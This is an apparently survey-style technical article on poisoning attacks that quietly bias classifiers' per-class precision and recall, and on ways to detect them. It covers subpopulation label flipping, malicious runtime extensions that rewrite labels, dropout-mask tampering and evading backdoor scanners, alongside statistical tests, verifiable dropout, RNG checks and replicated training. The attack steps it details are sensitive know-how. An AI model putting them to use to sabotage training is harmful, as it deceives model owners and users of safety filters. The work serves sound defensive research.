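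The threshold calculation underestimates this attack. By that calculation, the model should still recognise clear pictures of dogs when 40% of the dog labels are wrong. It is only a loose guide here, because a malicious participant relabels all of its dogs and the server averages trained weights instead of labels. The classes that the untampered model confused most often were not always the easiest to attack. It mistook dogs for cats 200 times and airplanes for birds only 16 times, but relabelling airplanes as birds caused the larger loss of recall in most settings.

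The attack's effect also depended on when the attackers took part. When they participated only in the first 75 rounds, the model usually recovered normal recall by the end of training. When they joined later, the result depended heavily on which participants the server picked for the last round. Recall for the attacked CIFAR-10 class was on average 12.1 points lower if that round included at least one malicious participant than if it included none. The thread attack also had to come at the end of training. An attacker can improve its odds of being picked by keeping its devices online when honest ones are not, for example during the day if participants' phones train only while charging.

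Some label-flipping attacks on federated learning target every class and lower overall accuracy enough for the model's owner to notice. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studied clients that swap the labels of all ten classes in pairs. With 40% of clients malicious and unevenly distributed data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.2% without a defence and 72.0% with the paper's defence. On MNIST, the figures were 49.8% and 98.7%.

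Rahman and colleagues' defence is relevant to per-class attacks because it uses per-class counts. The server estimates the shared model's accuracy on each class, works out what accuracy each client should report given its mix of classes, and looks for clients that report less. It also checks the direction of each client's update to the last layer. The defence caught every attacker in the main tests, but detection was limited when clients had very different data and the attackers lied in their reports. The tests did not include a client that relabels only one class. Such a client's accuracy would be closer to the expected value, so the defence might take longer to detect it.

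### Attacking part of a class

An attacker can also concentrate on examples that resemble one another. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, assumed an attacker who can add examples to the training data but cannot see or change the rest. The attacker has a separate dataset of the same kind and uses it in three steps:

1. Train a substitute network and record its internal representation of each example.
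2. Divide the examples into 100 clusters with similar representations.
3. Choose a cluster, give examples from it a single wrong label, and add them to the owner's training data.

The table shows the average results for the five worst-affected clusters when the attacker added as many mislabelled examples as each cluster contained. All the figures are for new test examples. The first three networks were pretrained on other data, and the last was a small network trained from scratch.

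| Task | Added examples | Accuracy lost in the cluster (points) | Accuracy lost elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Gender from photographs of faces | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Income from census records | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

In the worst CIFAR-10 cluster, the error rate rose by 73.8 points after the attacker added 126 images to a training set of 25,000. Because a cluster contains only about 1% of the images, the added errors outside it lowered overall accuracy more than those inside it. For the five CIFAR-10 clusters, the cluster itself accounts for about 0.6 points of lost accuracy and the remaining images for about 1.3.

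These results are for the worst of many clusters, which Jagielski and colleagues picked after measuring the damage. A real attacker would have to predict which clusters are vulnerable, for example by rehearsing the attack on a substitute network. That prediction would be less accurate if the classifier's owner used a different type of network from the substitute. When the researchers built the CIFAR-10 clusters with another type of network, the worst ones lost only about 16 points.

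A subpopulation attack may be hard to see even in per-class figures. Suppose the worst cluster consists entirely of trucks and makes up a tenth of that class. A loss of 73.8 points in the cluster would lower recall for trucks by only about 7 points. Testing the right subgroup would show the damage, but the owner has to know which one to test.

In the census data, the attacker defined some subgroups by education, race and gender instead of by clustering. Accuracy for Black women with a high school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added twice as many examples as the group contained. In the face data, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. That group was probably tiny, because the largest loss for any group in this test was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates.

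Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods cannot resist such attacks. These methods decide each subpopulation's label using only the examples in that subpopulation. If the data contain *n* examples from *k* subpopulations, the smallest subpopulation has at most *n*/*k* examples. An attacker can add an equal number with the wrong label, and no method of this kind can then distinguish the genuine examples from the added ones.

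The proof does not fully describe neural networks, which also learn from examples outside the subpopulation. None of the attacked subpopulations fell to zero accuracy, even when mislabelled examples outnumbered correctly labelled ones by two to one. The proof also does not account for human checks, and a person who sees a picture of a truck labelled "airplane" can tell that the label is wrong.

### Changing labels in memory

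The attacks above leave wrong labels in a dataset, where someone may find them. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) changes the labels only while the program is running. The attacker publishes a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, software that runs a network's computations. A small detector inside the extension recognises the chosen images as they pass through memory and overwrites their labels. Signing the dataset would not reveal the attack, because the stored labels remain correct.

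The researchers divided each of three image datasets into 40 clusters and relabelled one cluster during the last two epochs. The finished models assigned between 96% and 100% of new images from that cluster to the attacker's class. Overall accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and performance on the remaining images fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

The reported accuracy losses are smaller than expected for a typical cluster. One cluster out of 40 contains 2.5% of the images on average, so a model that recognised most of them before the attack would lose over 2 points on that cluster alone. One CIFAR-10 network lost 1.2 points overall, with about 0.5 coming from the other images and only 0.7 from the chosen cluster. That cluster may have been unusually small, or the untampered network may have recognised few of its images. Either way, the same attack on an average cluster would probably be easier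 to notice.

### Examples that the test set does not contain

Two other attacks from 2026 evade ordinary per-class tests. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang and Miller (2026) add examples of a class the classifier does not have and label them as one it does. The network then treats them as a variety of the known class. Ana's attacker could add images of a newly banned product, labelled "benign". Her test set contains only benign, violent and explicit images, so the confusion matrix could look normal. Precision for "benign" would fall only on the live site, where users upload images of the banned product.

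*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a related problem in malware detection. Its poisoning tests used 99 classifiers for each dataset, with different amounts of mislabelled malware in the training data. As the amount grew, more specially modified malware evaded detection, while F1 scores on clean data changed little. In one example, the F1 score was 0.996, with a recall of 99.2% and a precision of 99.99%. Ordinary malware remains detectable, so this is not strictly a per-class attack. But a malware detector routinely encounters modified files, so its recall on clean test files may be a poor estimate of its recall in use.

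### "Poisoned Acoustics"

The most striking result for plain label flipping comes from Dahme, who used about 9,600 audio recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, and the rest were trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars, trained a small convolutional network on spectrograms of the recordings, and repeated each setting with three random seeds.

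| Flipped labels | Overall accuracy | Test trucks labelled "car" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme concludes that flipping 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, makes a network miss almost all trucks without any loss of accuracy. The figures are too inconsistent to support this.

The first difficulty is that the reported accuracy does not change. Trucks make up 2.7% of the examples, so if the untampered network recognised nearly all of them, missing 95.7% should lower accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme calculates a similar drop of 2.9 points and says this is smaller than the variation between training runs. But the table shows no drop, and the paper gives no range for accuracy across the three seeds.

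The 192 flips are also impossible as described, because Dahme says that the training set contains only about 182 trucks. The three totals are 0.5%, 1% and 2% of all 9,600 recordings, including the test recordings. Perhaps the program relabelled every training truck and stopped, or perhaps it also changed trucks outside the training set, in which case some test labels could be wrong too.

Finally, relabelling about a quarter of the training trucks had the same effect as relabelling all of them, whereas changing more labels did more damage in the federated and class-oriented experiments and in the intrusion detector. By the threshold calculation, flipping a quarter of the labels should affect only trucks with less than about a 67% probability of being a truck rather than a car. Nearly all the trucks would have to be in that range for the calculation to explain the result.

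The simplest explanation is that the untampered network already labelled most trucks as cars. A program that always answers "car" would be 84.4% accurate on this dataset, only 3.2 points below Dahme's network. If it also recognised about half of the trams, it would match the network's accuracy. If the network never learned to recognise trucks, flipping their labels would leave both the accuracy and the share of missed trucks almost unchanged, as in the table.

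This explanation conflicts with the "about 0%" in the first row. That figure may be a placeholder for "no attack" rather than a measurement, since it would be surprising if a network trained mostly on cars hardly ever mistook trucks for cars. Recall for trucks before the attack would settle the question, but Dahme does not report it.

Alternatively, the untampered network may have recognised trucks but also labelled many cars as trucks. The attack would then have corrected those errors, which could have offset the new ones it caused. This would require a close coincidence, since about 37 newly correct recordings would have to balance about 37 newly wrong ones.

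Dahme's backdoor experiment is consistent with a network that could not recognise trucks in the first place. In this version, the 48 relabelled recordings also carried a small white square as a trigger. The network labelled 94.87% of test trucks "car", whether or not they carried the square. Dahme attributes this to the shortage of correctly labelled trucks, but about 134 remained. The 94.87% figure corresponds to 37 of 39 trucks, and a 15% test set would contain about 39. If the test set had exactly 39, the gap between 94.9% and 95.7% in the table is a single truck across three runs.

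The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a network can be 87.6% accurate on this dataset and miss almost every truck, so an owner who checks only overall accuracy could accept such a network. The arithmetic for rare classes in the theory section does not depend on this experiment. To show that 48 flipped labels caused the failure, Dahme would need to publish the untampered network's confusion matrix and repeat the test with fewer and fewer flips until the effect weakens.

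## Measuring the shift on a finished model

An owner with labelled test images can compute a confusion matrix for any finished model. Knowing what the matrix should look like is harder, because untampered models also differ from one another. Low precision for one class is a warning sign only if untampered training rarely produces it, so a useful test starts by measuring how much results vary between untampered training runs.

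### How much honest models differ

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained several networks from scratch ten times each and measured how much the results varied. The table shows their ResNet-18 results. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one run from the average.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation of recall in the most variable class (points) |
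|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 0.17 | about 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 0.25 | about 5.8 |

The last column comes from the ratios in the paper, which are 4 for CIFAR-10 and 23 for CIFAR-100.

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from the number of test images. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images but only 100 per class. If predictions changed independently from run to run, a class's recall would vary about ten times as much as overall accuracy. Picking the most variable of 100 classes, each measured over only ten runs, would raise the ratio to about 16. The gap between 16 and 23 suggests that some classes really are less stable than others. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 4, the ratio that Zhuang and colleagues found.

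Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation. Graphics processors add up numbers in an unpredictable order, which causes small rounding differences that grow during training. With every seed fixed, the standard deviation of accuracy was still 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100. Software can force a fixed order, but training then took anywhere from 1% longer to about seven times as long, depending on the network and the hardware.

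Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the main source of such variation. They trained a small network 50 times to predict high incomes from census data, and measured how far its true and false positive rates differed between men and women. This gap varied much more between runs than the F1 score did. The gaps at each epoch had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same data order but different starting weights, and only 0.04 between runs with the same starting weights but different data orders. Predictions were least stable for high-earning women, the smallest group in the data.

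Test accuracy can vary between training runs even when the resulting models barely differ in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that it would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the variation came from chance differences on borderline test images. After four epochs, the two figures were 0.56 and 0.52 points, so the models did differ in quality. Yuan and colleagues trained their networks for 5 to 20 epochs, so some of their variation probably reflected differences in quality too. Jordan did not measure variation for individual classes.

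The newest evidence is from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same pretrained model with six different seeds. The six error rates lay within 0.04 points of one another on recordings like those used in training, but spanned 8.57 points on recordings from another source. In a third dataset, the error rates for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, spanned 4.68 points, whereas the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. Turning dropout off left 78% of the variation in the main fairness measure, so an owner would still have to allow for variation between runs without dropout. Transcription is a different task from classification, but these results show that one group's results can be unstable even when the overall score is stable.

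In the most variable CIFAR-100 class, a difference of 8 points in recall between two honest ResNet-18 runs would be unremarkable, so an attack that shifted recall by that much could pass for chance. The equivalent difference on CIFAR-10 is about one point.

An attacker can also exploit the data order that causes this variation. Ganesh and colleagues gave 50 trained networks one more epoch with the data in a chosen order. The epoch contained all the usual examples, but its final batches had a fixed ratio of high to low earners among women, or among men. This substantially changed accuracy for particular groups but barely changed overall accuracy, except at extreme ratios. The result is better evidence that data order could serve a per-class attack than the reordering experiments described earlier, which measured only overall accuracy. However, it concerned classes within a group.

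### Testing the apple result

Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 attack raised recall for apples from 80.2% to 98.0%. The test set contains 100 apples. If an honest model recognises 80.2% of all apples, its measured recall will still vary with the choice of test images. The standard error gives the size of this variation:

standard error = √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of test images) = √(0.802 × 0.198 / 100) ≈ 4.0 points

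The rise of 17.8 points is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 8 times in a million. An owner who checks all 100 classes has 100 chances of a false alarm, so the simplest correction multiplies that probability by 100. The result is 0.08%, still far below the usual 5% limit. The standard error is only a rough guide when recall is close to 100%, but an exact calculation gives an even smaller probability.

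The fall in precision is stronger evidence. The attacked model labelled about 208 images "apple". If its true precision were 81.7%, the standard error would be 2.7 points. The observed fall of 34.6 points is almost 13 times that.

Both calculations account for the choice of test images but not for real differences between models trained without an attack. Adding test images reduces only the error that comes from choosing them. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval around one measure of unfairness became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

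The combined size of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. The next table shows the combined error in the rise in apple recall, under three assumptions about how much recall varies between honest runs.

| Assumed standard deviation between runs (points) | Combined standard deviation (points) | Size of the rise in standard deviations | Significant after correction for 100 classes? |
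|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 2.5, or ten times that of accuracy | 4.7 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 5.8, as in the most variable class | 7.0 | 2.5 | No |

The last two assumptions use figures from Zhuang and colleagues' ResNet-18, a different network. Yuan and colleagues trained five honest models but do not report the spread of recall for apples, so we can't tell which row is closest to the truth. The last row is probably too cautious. The standard error already covers borderline images whose classification changes at random from run to run, so adding the full 5.8 points counts some variation twice. The fall in precision would remain significant even if honest precision varied by 5.8 points.

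A better test is to train several reference models and run them on the same images as the suspect model. But five reference models give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, a suspect model has to be about 11 standard deviations from the average of five references for the difference to be significant after correction for 100 classes. With ten references, the threshold drops to about 5.5. If the owner names a single class in advance, such as "benign", it is only about 3 with five references.

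An owner may be able to estimate the spread with less computation by training one reference model and measuring it after each of many late epochs. Ganesh and colleagues found that the fairness gap varied about as much across the late epochs of one run as across 200 separate runs. This method may underestimate the spread if the learning rate shrinks towards zero, because the model then barely changes from one epoch to the next. The owner should train the reference model on trusted machines, since a dishonest provider could tamper with every saved copy.

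Rare classes are harder to test. With 25 test apples instead of 100, the standard error doubles to 8 points. Even if the attacked model recognised all 25, the result would not be significant after the correction, because an unattacked model would do the same about 0.4% of the time. A perfect score needs at least 35 apples to be significant, even ignoring run-to-run variation. An owner can collect extra images of rare classes for the recall test, but must then adjust precision for the changed class shares.

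### Comparing predicted and true counts

A simpler check needs no reference model. Recall and precision both start from the number of correct predictions of a class, so dividing one by the other cancels that number out:

recall / precision = predicted count / true count

A ratio of 2 means the model predicts the class twice as often as it occurs. The table shows this ratio for the neuron separation results.

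| Dataset and target class | Ratio before the attack | Ratio after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, zeros | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, planes | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| CIFAR-100, apples | 0.98 | 2.08 |

The check also works on most of Yuan and colleagues' twelve blind attacks. The ratio for the intended class was above 1.1 in nine runs and fell to 0.77 in the run that moved towards horses instead of deer. Without an attack, the average ratios for the seven classes involved were between 0.97 and 1.06.

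The highest of those ratios without tampering is for frogs. The untampered network wrongly labelled about 169 images "frog" and missed about 112 real frogs. If both kinds of error were equally likely, the difference between two such counts would have a standard deviation of about 17, so the actual difference of 57 is too large to be chance. An untampered network can therefore lean slightly towards a class, and a statistically significant ratio isn't enough on its own to justify suspicion. Nobody has established a standard limit, but 2.08 is far outside the range for these untampered networks. A model trained on very uneven classes may have ratios well away from 1 without any tampering.

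The ratio misses attacks whose errors balance. If a model labels 20 violent images "benign" and 20 benign images "violent", both classes lose precision and recall, but the number of images given each label stays the same. The ratio also changes little when the target class is very common. If 95% of images are benign, a filter that lets everything through has a "benign" ratio of only 1.05. The ratios for the banned classes fall to zero, so the owner should calculate the ratio for every class. An attack on one subpopulation may change all the ratios too little to notice.

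### Watching predictions in use

Once a model is in use, the owner can still count its predictions but usually doesn't know the true classes. Pearson's chi-squared test compares such counts with expected ones. Prabhu and colleagues describe it as a test for random number generators, but the formula works for any set of categories:

χ² = sum over all classes of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

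Suppose an owner expects 98 of 10,000 images to be labelled "apple" and the model labels 208 that way. The apple class alone then adds about 123 to the chi-squared statistic. For an unattacked model with 100 classes, the statistic summed over all classes would average 99 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the attack would stand out.

The expected counts are hard to choose. Many monitoring systems look for label shift, also called prior shift, by comparing today's predictions with earlier ones. An attack during training affects the model from its first day in use, so it causes no sudden change for this comparison to detect. The expected counts must come from another source, such as a trusted older model or a hand-labelled sample of inputs.

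Real changes in the inputs can look the same as an attack. Suppose 98% of uploads to Ana's site are benign, 1% violent and 1% explicit, and her filter makes errors at the rates in the first confusion matrix. It labels about 90,610 of every 100,000 uploads "benign". If an attack doubled the share of banned images that the filter lets through, and changed nothing else, that count would rise by 450. The count's standard deviation from chance alone is about 92, so the test would detect the rise. But the count would rise by the same amount without an attack if the banned share of uploads fell from 2% to about 1.35%.

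Running a trusted model and the new one on the same live inputs solves this problem, since a change in the uploads affects both. Disagreement alone is not suspicious, since Zhuang and colleagues found that two honest ResNet-50 networks with nearly identical accuracy disagreed on about 15% of ImageNet images. Between honest models, most of these disagreements should cancel out for each class. If one model labels many more images "benign" than the other, people can inspect the disputed images and decide which model is wrong.

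### Why trigger scanners have little to find

Most tools for finding tampered models look for backdoors. One of the best known is Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. It works in three steps:

1. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign every image from the other classes to that class.
2. It records the size of each patch.
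3. It flags any class whose patch is unusually small.

A backdoor gives the attacker a shortcut, such as a small sticker that makes the model classify any traffic sign as a speed limit sign, so the search should find a small patch for that class. A per-class attack creates no such shortcut. The attacked CIFAR-100 model labels more images "apple", but most of the additional images are presumably ambiguous, and a clear photograph of a lorry would still need a large change to get that label. The patch for "apple" might shrink slightly because some images are closer to the boundary, but probably not enough to stand out. Wang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor excludes attacks that only teach the model wrong labels.

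They also considered checking whether a model's ordinary errors lean towards one class, but rejected this check because it consistently failed to detect the backdoor in one of their traffic sign models. It is still the natural check for an attack that shifts per-class precision and recall.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor scanners such as Neural Cleanse as signature-based, meaning that they rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like. A dishonest trainer can get even a backdoor past Neural Cleanse by using a lower learning rate for the poisoned examples. A clean scan therefore gives the model's owner little reassurance about backdoors and almost none about per-class attacks.

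Meta Neural Trojan Detection is more general. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train many small networks, some clean and some with backdoors, and feed each the same few inputs. They then train a separate classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs. With only ten inputs, the method reached an average AUC of 97%, where AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

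The four kinds of attack that Xu and colleagues focus on all use triggers, so the 97% does not measure how well the method would find a per-class attack. Yuan and colleagues suggest the method as a possible way to notice the effects of their attack, but they did not try it. In principle, a defender could add networks with per-class attacks to the training examples. A class bias affects outputs on ordinary images, so it might be easier to find than a hidden trigger. But the small training networks can be much less accurate than the suspect model, and their run-to-run variation might hide a modest shift.

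Xu and colleagues also tried training the detector on clean models alone, so that it flags anything unusual. This version would suit per-class attacks because it needs no examples of the attack, but it worked well only in some cases. A defender who has labelled test images would do better to start with the confusion matrix, which measures the shift directly.

### Could Ana have missed it?

Yuan and colleagues' own results make it hard to believe that Ana found her model's precision and recall acceptable. If her filter had changed as much as the CIFAR-10 network did, its precision for "benign" would have fallen by about 20 points. She might well have accepted a fall of about 2 points, as in the MNIST attack, but a change that small would not have let many more banned images through.

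She could have missed a large change if she had no earlier figures for comparison. The untampered CIFAR-100 network recognised only 61% of images on average, so a precision of 47.1% might not stand out in a list of 100 classes. The 98.0% recall beside it should have stood out, and such a figure is easier to notice in a filter with only a few classes. She might also have looked only at averages over all classes, which barely change when there are many classes.

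The make-up of the test set is another possible explanation. If nearly all her images were benign, precision for "benign" would barely have moved, for the reason given in the theory section. Recall for the banned classes would reveal the problem only if the test set contained enough banned images like those users upload.

Yuan and colleagues concede that a comprehensive statistical analysis could in principle detect all of these attacks. They argue that the analysis would require a perfect test set and the correct value of every measure, and that attackers can weaken the attack to avoid detection. However, a labelled test set and the ratio of predicted to true counts for each class would be enough to expose the attack in both of their CIFAR results.

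A weaker attack could go undetected. If it raised the number of false positives from 18 to 28 in 10,000 images, chance and run-to-run variation could easily explain the increase. On a site with a million uploads a day, the attack would let through about 1,000 images on top of the 1,800 or so that the model would have let through without it. That is a serious increase, but smaller than the sudden surge of banned images in the story.

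### Tracing the cause

Even a shift too large to be chance does not prove an attack. An engineer who corrects for the wrong class shares could produce a ratio of 2, and so could a data pipeline that accidentally includes many images twice.

Retraining can narrow down the cause. If the owner trains several new models on trusted machines with the same data and code, and they all show the same shift, the cause is probably in the data or the code. If none does, something probably went wrong in the original run. Sabotage is still only one possibility, because a dropout function that hides the wrong examples produces the same biased model whether somebody planted the fault or made a mistake. To tell sabotage from a mistake, investigators need evidence from the training run, such as the software that ran and the masks it used.

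## Trials of methods that check how a model was trained

A cloud company accused of hand-picking its dropout masks could blame chance and say, in the words of Yuan and colleagues, that "it's all about probability". This excuse is weak if somebody saved the masks.

Chance is a weak explanation for a blank column, meaning a neuron that is off for every example in a batch, even over a whole training run. At a dropout rate of one half, the probability that a given neuron is off for all 128 examples in a batch is 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs had about 4,200 steps. For a layer of 100 neurons, the chance of finding even one blank column anywhere in an honest run of that length is about one in 10<sup>33</sup>. The neuron separation attack would produce ten in almost every step.

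A blank column is evidence of the attack because the attack almost always produces one and honest dropout almost never does. The investigator has to compare the two explanations this way because, if the only evidence were the mask's low probability, the company could reply that every mask is improbable. A mask for 128 examples and 100 neurons has 12,800 entries, so each possible mask has a probability of 2<sup>−12,800</sup> under honest dropout.

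A more careful attacker could avoid blank columns by using a mask that switches a neuron off for every plane and for 44% of the other images, so that it is off for the expected 50% of images overall. Nobody has tested whether such a mask would bias a model. An owner who knows the labels could still find the pattern, because a batch contains about 13 planes and untampered dropout switches a given neuron off for all 13 only about once in 8,000 batches.

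### What keeping the masks would cost

Yuan and colleagues consider recording every mask too resource-intensive. They give no figures, but each entry in a mask takes one bit, so a mask for 128 examples and 100 neurons takes 1,600 bytes.

| Training run | All masks | Masks from one step in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 epochs, one layer of 100 neurons | 7 MB | 0.07 MB |
| CIFAR-100, 20 epochs, one layer of 4,096 neurons | 460 MB | 5 MB |
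| GPT-2, one pass over 1.1 million tokens, all 37 dropout layers | about 4 GB | about 40 MB |

The second row uses the width of the fully connected layers in the original VGG-16. Anyone who can afford the training could store any of these amounts without serious expense. Large language models would need far more storage if they used dropout throughout, but a sample of steps would be enough to expose neuron separation, because that attack tampers with nearly every step. Sampling one step in 100 would usually miss an attack confined to a single step.

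Ana may already have had the masks. If dropout was one of the operations she logged, she could read its mask from her log, since any neuron with a nonzero input and a zero output was off. Anyone checking that a dropout layer scaled its surviving values correctly has to see which values survived.

If an intruder has replaced only the dropout function, the rest of the program can still log that function's output accurately. But a dishonest cloud operator can falsify the log.

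Replaying the masks from a seed takes almost no storage. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch's basic random function took 0.015 milliseconds to generate 1,000 numbers on an ordinary processor. At that speed, regenerating all the masks for the CIFAR-100 run would take about a minute. The replay shows which masks the program should have used, so the owner still needs evidence of which ones it did use.

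### Verifiable Dropout

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Dropout*, designed a system that supplies some of this evidence even if the trainer is dishonest. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change completely if anyone alters the data. It also uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. For each dropout operation, the system works as follows:

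1. The auditor sends the trainer a fresh random number, so that the trainer cannot prepare masks in advance.
2. The trainer combines this number with the model's name, the training step, the batch and the layer, and hashes the result.
3. The trainer signs the hash with a secret key. A hash of the signature becomes the seed for this one mask.
4. A fixed procedure expands the seed into a stream of random numbers. A neuron stays on for an example if its number is above a threshold set by the dropout rate.
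5. The trainer converts the layer's inputs to whole numbers and runs dropout on them inside a program that produces a proof. The proof comes with hashes of the mask and the output.
6. The auditor checks the signature, the seed, the proof and the hashes.

Binding the seed to the step and layer prevents the trainer from reusing a convenient mask at another step or layer. Lee and colleagues tested the system on grids from 8 × 16 to 32 × 64, or 128 to 2,048 entries. Their ordinary Python version and the version inside the proof program produced matching masks. They give proving times only in charts, with a scale from about 6 to 40 seconds.

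Real layers are much larger. If a proof for 2,048 entries takes 30 seconds and the time grows in proportion to the number of entries, the 100-neuron layer would need about three minutes per step, or nine days for the whole CIFAR-10 run. The 4,096-neuron layer would need about two hours for a single step. Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random subset of steps. For the 100-neuron layer, proving one step in 100 would take a little over two hours. The trainer would have to commit to all the masks before learning which steps the auditor had picked.

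The researchers tried three kinds of tampering. They replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout rate from the one in the proof, and changed the layer's claimed values while reusing an old proof. The system detected all three every time. They did not run a neuron separation attack against it or train a complete model with it.

The most important weakness is that the proof is not tied to the training run. It covers dropout on numbers the trainer supplies, but does not establish that those numbers came from the previous layer or that the next layer received the result. A dishonest trainer could prove that one mask was generated correctly and train with another. Preventing this would require the proof to cover the neighbouring layers, and eventually the whole training step.

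The signature scheme has a smaller weakness. Lee and colleagues use Ed25519, which normally gives one signature for each message, but a signer who departs from the standard procedure can produce many valid signatures for the same message and choose among the resulting seeds. The neuron separation attack would still fail, because no feasible number of attempts would find a mask with even one blank column. Verifiable random functions, which Yuan and colleagues had suggested as a defence, prevent this choice of seeds because they allow only one valid output for each input.

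The system also gives the auditor the seed, from which the auditor can calculate the mask, although Lee and colleagues say the masks stay private. The layer's values do stay private.

### Checking the random numbers

RNGGuard, from Prabhu and colleagues, checks the functions that generate random numbers. It first analyses a library's source code to find every function that depends, directly or indirectly, on a short list of basic random functions. When the training program starts, RNGGuard replaces those basic functions in memory. In static mode, it then makes sure that each function has a safely seeded generator. In dynamic mode, it also takes samples of 100 random numbers and tests whether they follow the expected distribution.

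One epoch of training a small network on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. Prabhu and colleagues sped up the dynamic mode in a separate experiment on differentially private training, which adds random noise so that little can be learned from the model about any one example. An epoch took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with full testing. When they ran the tests in parallel with training and tested only every tenth sequence of random numbers, an epoch took 108 seconds.

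The dynamic mode gives a warning when a result at least as extreme as the one observed would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. About one test in 100 will therefore give a warning even when nobody has tampered with the numbers. A run of 4,200 steps with one test per step would produce about 42 false warnings, so the owner would need a stricter limit or a way to combine the results.

The researchers tested RNGGuard against an attack by altering a function that sets a network's starting weights so that it drew from the wrong distribution. RNGGuard detected both that the altered function called the wrong basic function and that its output failed the statistical test. The researchers did not test RNGGuard against the dropout attack.

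This method would probably miss a dropout layer that generates random numbers properly but then does not use them. The source analysis would find a call to an approved function, and the numbers would pass every test. PyTorch's own dropout is also a problem because it generates its random numbers inside compiled code, so replacing Python functions does not affect it.

Testing the masks instead of the random numbers would help against the neuron separation attack only if the test counted how often each neuron is switched off, because the attack keeps the total number of switched-off neurons normal.

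Software signing is a simpler defense against an altered library. Prabhu and colleagues mention two existing tools, in-toto and Sigstore, that protect software packages from malicious changes. An owner who compares the installed dropout code with a signed release would notice a replacement, unless the attacker had also compromised the release.

### Repeating parts of the training elsewhere

Jia and colleagues compare the work of several cloud providers, assuming that honest ones will return similar models. One provider does the whole training run in short stretches. For some randomly chosen stretches, the model's owner also sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers. The owner then measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves, looks for the tightest cluster of distances, and tests whether the main provider's model belongs to the honest group.

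The usual distance measure, Zest, compares how the models respond to many partly masked versions of the same inputs. This worked better than comparing weights, because a provider could plant a backdoor and still keep its weights close to those of an honestly trained model by lowering the learning rate.

In the main experiment, eight of the 16 providers planted backdoors, each in a different way. Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly. It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. The abstract gives 99.6% as the share of malicious providers identified, but that is the share of all providers classified correctly.

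The extra work depends on the number of providers and repeated stretches. If *m* stretches of *k* steps each go to *n* providers, the additional training is:

extra steps = *m* × *k* × (*n* − 1)

The CIFAR-10 run had 45 stretches. Sending one stretch to all 16 providers adds about a third to the cost of the run, while sending it to five adds about 9%. If an attacker tampers with only one step, the chance that a repeated stretch includes it is *m* × *k*, the number of repeated steps, divided by the total number of steps. An attack that affects every step is present in any stretch the owner picks.

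These experiments tested the method only on backdoors, not on per-class attacks. It might detect neuron separation, because honest providers would start from the attacked weights but use masks that let the separated neurons learn from every class. The bias should therefore begin to fade in their models but not in the attacker's. However, the attack may change too few predictions to be detected, perhaps only about 1% on CIFAR-100. An owner could make detection more likely by also comparing how often each returned model predicts each class.

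Detection was less reliable early in training. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor problem because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted early. This reasoning applies less well to neuron separation, whose masks protect an early bias. But the attacker must keep using those masks, so later stretches of training would still contain evidence.

The method also needs enough honest providers that act independently. It needed about six to exceed 95% accuracy, whether there were 8 or 22 providers in total. With only three providers, Jia and colleagues still detected the dishonest one by giving each provider the same job five times. They warn that the method could fail if colluding providers equal or outnumber the honest ones. If the owner's software package contains the tampered dropout layer, every provider will run it and their models will agree, just as they would under perfect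 collusion.

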